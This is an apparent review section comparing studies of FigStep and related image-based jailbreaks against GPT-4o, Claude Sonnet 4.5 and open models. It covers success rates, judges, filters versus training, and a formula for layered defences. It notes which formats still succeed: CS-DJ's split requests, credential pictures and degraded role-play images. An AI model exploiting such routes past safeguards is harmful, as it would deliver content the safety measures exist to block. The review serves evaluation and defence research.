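| Study | Model | Questions | Tries | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, from 2023 | GPT-4V | Apparently 50 | 10 | People | 34% |
| Gong and colleagues, later version | GPT-4o | Apparently 50 | Unclear | People | 48% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2024 | GPT-4V | 1,445 | Apparently 1 | Llama Guard | 0.07% |
| Ying and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4V | 500 | Apparently 1 | GPT-4o | 7.8% |
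| Ying and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4o | 500 | Apparently 1 | GPT-4o | 24.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-4o | 313 | 1 | GPT-4o-mini | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 313 | 1 | GPT-4o-mini | 1% |

GPT-4o is the only model here with results from both 2024 and 2026, and the fall in its ASR to zero is probably real. The StrongREJECT questions omit legal, financial and health advice, which made up 30% of the original set. But excluding those topics from Ying's results would raise GPT-4o's ASR from 24% to 28%, so the change of topics can't explain the fall. The judge probably doesn't explain it either, since no reply came close to the judge's threshold for a success.

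There is less evidence about how other companies' assistants changed. The 1% result for Claude can't show whether it improved, because there is no earlier FigStep result for a Claude model. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) include FigStep among the 13 attacks in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, a toolbox for testing models. The eight hosted models they test include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.5 and Qwen3-VL-Plus. They score replies on harmfulness, fit with the request and level of detail, so their results aren't directly comparable with the success rates in this section.

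Neither GPT-4o nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 is its developer's current flagship, and the table contains no FigStep rate for the newest assistants.

### Newer assistants on other rendered requests

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in August 2026, including members of the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. It compared typed instructions with instructions rendered as images, using its own benchmark rather than FigStep. Each model was tested on 16,320 cases, which combined 272 harmful aims, six ways of framing the request, five kinds of related picture, and a typed or rendered instruction. Both the typed and rendered versions included the related picture, so the comparison separates the effect of rendering from the effect of attaching an image.

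The average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. Half of GPT-5's cases used typed instructions and half used instructions rendered as images, so its ASR on the rendered cases was at most 4.34%. However, GPT-5 was also the judge, and it may have missed harm in its own replies for the same reason that it produced them.

Rendering the instruction as an image didn't consistently raise the attack success rate across the 16 models. The framing of the request mattered most, and pictures of identity credentials or authorisation documents made models notably more likely to comply. The team also reports a rate that excludes cases where the model misread or misunderstood the request, so that these errors aren't counted as safe behaviour.

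Low rates on clear text don't guarantee low rates elsewhere, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to Song's degraded role-play images showed.

### Where a hosted assistant's refusals come from

Jia and colleagues divide defences into those outside the model, which check or change its input or output, and those inside it, which steer the model as it writes or change its weights through training. Someone testing a hosted assistant usually sees only the final reply. Suppose an input filter blocks a share $f$ of harmful requests, the model answers a share $a$ of those that remain, and an output classifier catches a share $g$ of its harmful answers. Then

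$$\text{ASR} = (1-f)\,a\,(1-g).$$

A model deployed without filters that answers 1% of harmful requests has an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%. A model that answers 25% has the same ASR if an input filter and an output classifier each block 80% of what reaches them ($0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.01$). Safety training has worked far better on the first model, but a test of the finished service would not show the difference.

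Filters could have contributed to the change. OpenAI had an input filter for text in images from the start, and it also described classifiers that monitor the text going into and out of GPT-4V. Hidden instructions could have contributed too. When Gong and colleagues told open models to check images for harmful text, FigStep's attack success rate fell by 18 points on CogVLM and 10 on MiniGPT-4, but didn't change on LLaVA.

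The October 2026 study describes GPT-4o's zeros as "a genuine hard refusal", but its audit of blocking by the provider covers a different set of images, so it is unclear whether the refusals came from the model or the provider's filters. The best evidence that the model itself does some of the refusing comes from Balakrishnan and colleagues. With the provider's filters turned off, GPT-4o still answered only 7.7% of their rendered jailbreak prompts, although those were not in FigStep's format.

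Model updates also complicate matters because a company can change the weights, the filters or both while keeping the product's name. The GPT-4o of 2024 and the GPT-4o of 2026 may therefore not be the same system. Ying and colleagues similarly say their results don't rule out that FigStep worked on GPT-4V when it first appeared.

Familiarity with the test may also have lowered the ASR. Gong's team shared its method and results with OpenAI before submitting the paper, and the questions are public. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the model's pre-training data ended in October 2023, a month before the FigStep paper appeared. If the original GPT-4o learned to recognise FigStep, it must have done so in later training. OpenAI could have adapted a filter to FigStep at any time.

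The 2026 test used different questions, so memorising the original 500 would not be enough to pass it. Learning the format might be. Both assistants did much worse on CS-DJ, an attack that breaks a request into parts and shows them among unrelated pictures:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0% | 1% |
| CS-DJ | 28% | 32% |

One would expect this if the developers had trained or filtered specifically against FigStep, or if FigStep were easier to recognise as harmful because it shows the whole request in one place. A tester could separate these explanations by keeping the whole request visible while changing the layout and the typed instruction. GPT-4o also refused every request in the altered layouts that Chen and colleagues tried, which is evidence against a filter tied to the exact appearance of the original image, but not against one tied to the typed instruction.

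### What open-weight models add

Researchers can run open-weight models on their own computers without filters, so any refusal comes from the model and the instructions they give it. With one try per question, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 13% of the FigStep requests in the October 2026 test, compared with 82% for LLaVA-1.5-13B in 2023.

The judges and questions differ here too, but human and automatic judges differed by only about 20 points in 2023, which is too little to explain this fall. Some newer open models therefore refuse FigStep much more often without a filter, and training is the most plausible reason. Not every newer model does, since GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking answered 73% in the 2026 test.

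Open models already differed in 2024, when *Red Teaming GPT-4V* reported attack success rates of 14.5% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 36.0% for MiniGPT-4 under the same judge. Chen and colleagues suggest that the underlying language models explain the difference, because Qwen's developers had fine-tuned theirs on safety data, while the Vicuna model inside MiniGPT-4 had no such training.

Training alone can bring FigStep's attack success rate (ASR) to zero, as it did for the open model LLaVA-1.5 after fine-tuning on VLGuard. Training could also explain GPT-4o's ASR of zero. The difference between the hosted and open models in the 2026 test doesn't measure the effect of filters, because the two groups also differed in developer, training data and probably size.

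To measure how much training contributed, a developer would send the same FigStep images to archived and current versions of one model, first with every filter off and then with the filters on. The change between versions with the filters off would measure the effect of updates to the model, and the difference between results with the filters off and on would measure the effect of the filters. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can run the full comparison for GPT-4o and Claude, because outside researchers have neither the weights nor control over every filter.
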